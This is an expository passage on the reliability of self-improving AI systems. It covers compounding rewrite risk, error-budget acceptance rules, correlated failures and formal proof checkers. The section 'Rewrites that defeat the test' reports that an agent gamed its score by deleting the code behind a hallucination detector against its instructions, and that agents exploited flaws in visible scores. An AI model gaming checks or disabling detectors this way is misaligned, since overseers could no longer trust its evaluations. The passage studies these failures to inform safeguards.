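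The same arithmetic lies behind the argument about an emulated person who makes billions of small changes to himself. For the property to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion rewrites, the risk of losing it at each one could be only about 1 in 100 billion. Showing a failure rate that low with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 billion independent trials without a failure. The researcher who made the argument knew of no way other than formally verified proof for a person to be confident enough about most of the changes.

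Existing test sets are far too small to catch rare faults reliably. If a rewrite introduces a fault that shows up in one task out of a thousand, it has an 82 per cent chance of passing a 200-task test.

Self-modifying systems can lose some properties gradually. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for self-improving systems, warns that many changes can add up to a large departure from a system's objectives even if none of them breaks a rule. If the acceptance rule lets each version be 0.1 per cent less reliable than the one before, reliability can fall to 37 per cent of its original level after 1,000 versions. Comparing every version with the original instead of its parent would prevent this, as long as the comparison measures the right property.

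### When an endless chain has limited risk

A constant risk, however small, eventually destroys the property with near certainty. The total stays bounded if the risks shrink fast enough. Let δₖ be the chance that rewrite k destroys the property. The chance that any rewrite ever does so is at most

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …

This holds whether or not the failures are independent. For example, δₖ = 0.05/(k(k + 1)) allows a risk of 2.5 per cent for the first rewrite, about 0.8 per cent for the second and 0.05 per cent for the tenth. The infinite series sums to 5 per cent.

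Risks that approach zero are not always enough to preserve the property forever. If δₖ = 0.001/k and the failures are independent, the sum of the risks grows without limit and the property is eventually lost. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of survival would fall to 37 per cent only after more than 10⁴³⁰ rewrites, so the eventual loss makes no practical difference for any chain that could be built.

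Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, turned this sum into a rule for accepting rewrites. Before each test, their system sets aside part of a total error budget. It then compares the new version with the current one on fresh data and accepts the new version only if the evidence is strong enough for that share of the budget. If the statistical assumptions hold, then however long the chain of rewrites gets, the chance of ever accepting one that doesn't improve the chosen score stays within the total budget.

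They tested the budget rule on a small numerical problem in which they knew the true value of every change. A simpler rule accepted any change that did better on eight sampled tasks, and in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs it accepted at least one that made the system worse. The budget rule never accepted a change that failed to improve the system, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change at a constant 5 per cent error level also produced no mistakes and took slightly fewer comparisons, so the experiment does not show that the shrinking budget itself helped.

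As the budget shrinks, real improvements become less likely to pass. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, with a limit of 512 observations, a real improvement had a 29 per cent chance of passing a test at the 5 per cent level, but less than a 5 per cent chance at the level for the tenth attempt. They also prove that if the strength of the evidence from each attempt has a fixed ceiling, the system will almost certainly accept only finitely many rewrites and then stop changing.

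Larger tests avoid this, and they don't have to grow very quickly. A formula in the same paper implies that a change that improves the average score by 0.1 needs about 2,400 comparisons to have a 90 per cent chance of acceptance on the first attempt, and about 6,300 on the thousandth. The size of the improvement matters more, since halving it quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

The guarantee covers one chosen score. A rewrite can raise that score and still destroy a property that the score does not measure.

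### Errors that occur together

The 37 per cent figure assumes that the 1,000 rewrites, each with a 0.1 per cent risk, fail independently. If the same hidden flaw instead affects either all the rewrites or none, with the same risk for each, the property survives with probability 99.9 per cent. If no two rewrites can both fail, the individual risks add up to 100 per cent, so the property is certain to be lost.

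Shared flaws are more dangerous when designers use several tests as a safeguard. Two independent tests that each miss 1 in 100 faults together miss 1 in 10,000. If both miss the same faults, together they still miss 1 in 100. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points to a way blind spots could get worse over time. If developers update an evaluator using outputs it previously selected, each round may reinforce its blind spots.

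*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows one assumption failing in many systems at once. In its experiment, programs had to check for permission before each protected action. Language models rewrote the programs to run more efficiently, for instance by storing the answer to a permission check and renewing it only when a version number changed. The rewritten programs passed every test. The researchers then changed the service so that permission could depend on a grant made elsewhere, which could be withdrawn without changing the version number. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized, 22 now acted without permission. The original program, which checked every time, still worked correctly.

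Finding such a fault doesn't necessarily stop the program that has it. In a second experiment, the researchers ran 48 histories using parts of existing self-improvement systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the system chose programs by their old scores, 22 histories kept an unsafe program to the end, although each of their archives contained a correct alternative. Rescoring the archive under the new conditions led the system to choose programs that were correct on the original test suite, but a few were still unsafe on a separate set of tests.

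Under another common rule, the system keeps its current program if no proposed replacement passes. If the current program has also failed, this rule leaves an unsafe program running. Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoided this by having the system return to an earlier program that passed the current tests, or pause if there was none. With such repairs, a chain can do better than (1 − δ)ⁿ, but only when somebody detects the fault and can undo the change.

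### Rewrites that defeat the test

A rewrite may also change what the test can detect. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found an example when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce one kind of hallucination. Given a very long input, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result without running anything.

To detect when the model was imitating a tool, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever it ran a real one. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was faking the tool's output. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 by deleting the code that added the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent results, but it no longer had any markers to copy, so the detector found nothing. Another agent made a real but incomplete improvement and scored 1.67, so a system that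 kept only the highest scorer would have kept the agent that disabled the detector.

The researchers saw this kind of cheating even though they had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they saw it more often when they left the code visible. AIDE² uses a similar precaution, in which the agent sees one set of scores while it works and the system uses another set to decide whether to accept a rewrite. On a separate group of tasks, the rate at which agents exploited flaws in the visible score fell from 55 to 32 per cent over the run, compared with 39 per cent for the human-built agent. This drop was encouraging because the system wasn't selecting for it, but the final agent still exploited such flaws in about a third of cases.

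Hidden tests also lose some value with use. A system that accepts rewrites based on a hidden score selects for whatever raises that score, including luck and flaws in the test, even if no agent ever reads it. For this reason, Wu and colleagues require new random samples for each decision, and Srikanth and colleagues checked their final agents on benchmarks that were not used for selection.

### Proofs that AI writes and a small program checks

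AI systems do rely on formal proof in mathematics. In 2026 they wrote proofs of major results in Lean. A proof may come from an enormous neural network that nobody understands, but Lean's *kernel*, which decides whether to accept the proof, is a small conventional program that applies a fixed set of rules.

An unreliable prover wastes time, but it can't make a correct kernel accept an invalid proof. Mathematicians therefore don't need to trust the prover, and the prover doesn't need to certify the kernel or itself. Mathematicians still have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the computer that runs them, and to check that the formal statement means what they intended. All of this stays true if the developers replace the prover with a far more capable one. Weaver's assistant, which reports theorems but does not act on them, was in the same position.

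Checking more proofs does not raise the upper limit on the risk of accepting a false theorem, because every proof relies on the same kernel and axioms. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the kernel or axioms have a fault that could let a false theorem through, then, barring hardware errors, the chance that a million accepted proofs include a false theorem is at most 1 in 10,000. If a million tests each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, at least one would almost certainly be wrong.

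This method works only for claims that someone can state formally. A proof can show that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one, but no one can yet formally state, let alone prove, that a new version of a coding agent will be more useful and equally honest.

### Replacing the checker

Suppose the system wants to replace the checker as well, perhaps because a new one is faster. It does not have to prove that the new checker accepts only true sentences. A weaker statement is enough:

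if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then φ has a proof that the old checker would accept.

This is a claim about two programs, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a theory from proving it. Anyone who trusted the old checker can then trust the new one equally.

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis described in a 2009 dissertation, starts with a simple proof checker and uses it to verify a more powerful one, which can take larger steps. It then switches to the new checker and repeats the process. The later checkers accept shorter proofs, but only of theorems that the first checker could also have verified with longer proofs.

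As with Weaver's extended theory, the original axioms must be more than consistent. They must be true, at least in what they imply about the existence of proofs. Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" proves that every sentence has a proof, so a system using these axioms would approve a new checker that accepted every sentence. The designers have to judge for themselves whether the axioms meet this requirement.

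A proof that the first checker is sound has to come from a stronger theory, just as each theory in the chain of weakening theories is proved sound by the stronger one before it. In 2014 Magnus Myreen and Davis used a different prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa prints only true theorems, and they extended the proof down to the machine code. In 2006 John Harrison had similarly used the prover HOL Light to prove the consistency of a version of its logic without the axiom that an infinite set exists. To cover the full logic, Harrison had to add an axiom asserting that a much larger set exists.

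Researchers verifying the provers Coq and Lean have met the same limit. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues used Coq to verify a checker for the core of Coq's own language. They had to assume that computations in that language always finish, which Coq cannot prove if Coq is consistent. In 2024 Mario Carneiro presented Lean4Lean, a checker for Lean written in Lean, and began using Lean to verify it. Such projects can find mistakes in a program meant to implement a logic, which is where most practical errors are likely to be, but they cannot give someone who doubts the logic a reason to accept it.

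If the new checker uses extra axioms, it may accept sentences that the old one never would, so its acceptance of a sentence no longer guarantees a proof from the old axioms. The system then needs some other reason to accept the new axioms. It also needs another reason to infer φ itself, rather than "φ has a proof", from the checker's acceptance of φ. That inference relies on the soundness schema, so the Löbian obstacle returns.

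Systems that rely on tests have no equivalent of Milawa's theorem. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine as changing both the agent that writes code and the agent that reviews it. Nobody can prove that the new reviewer approves only what the old one would have approved after more thought. Perrier (2026) notes that the Gödel machine keeps its background for proofs fixed and the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its benchmarks fixed. Wu and colleagues likewise put their evaluator and its error budget outside the code that the system may rewrite. Any change to the evaluator or the budget needs a separate justification, because a test result obtained under the old rules does not show that the new rules are sound.
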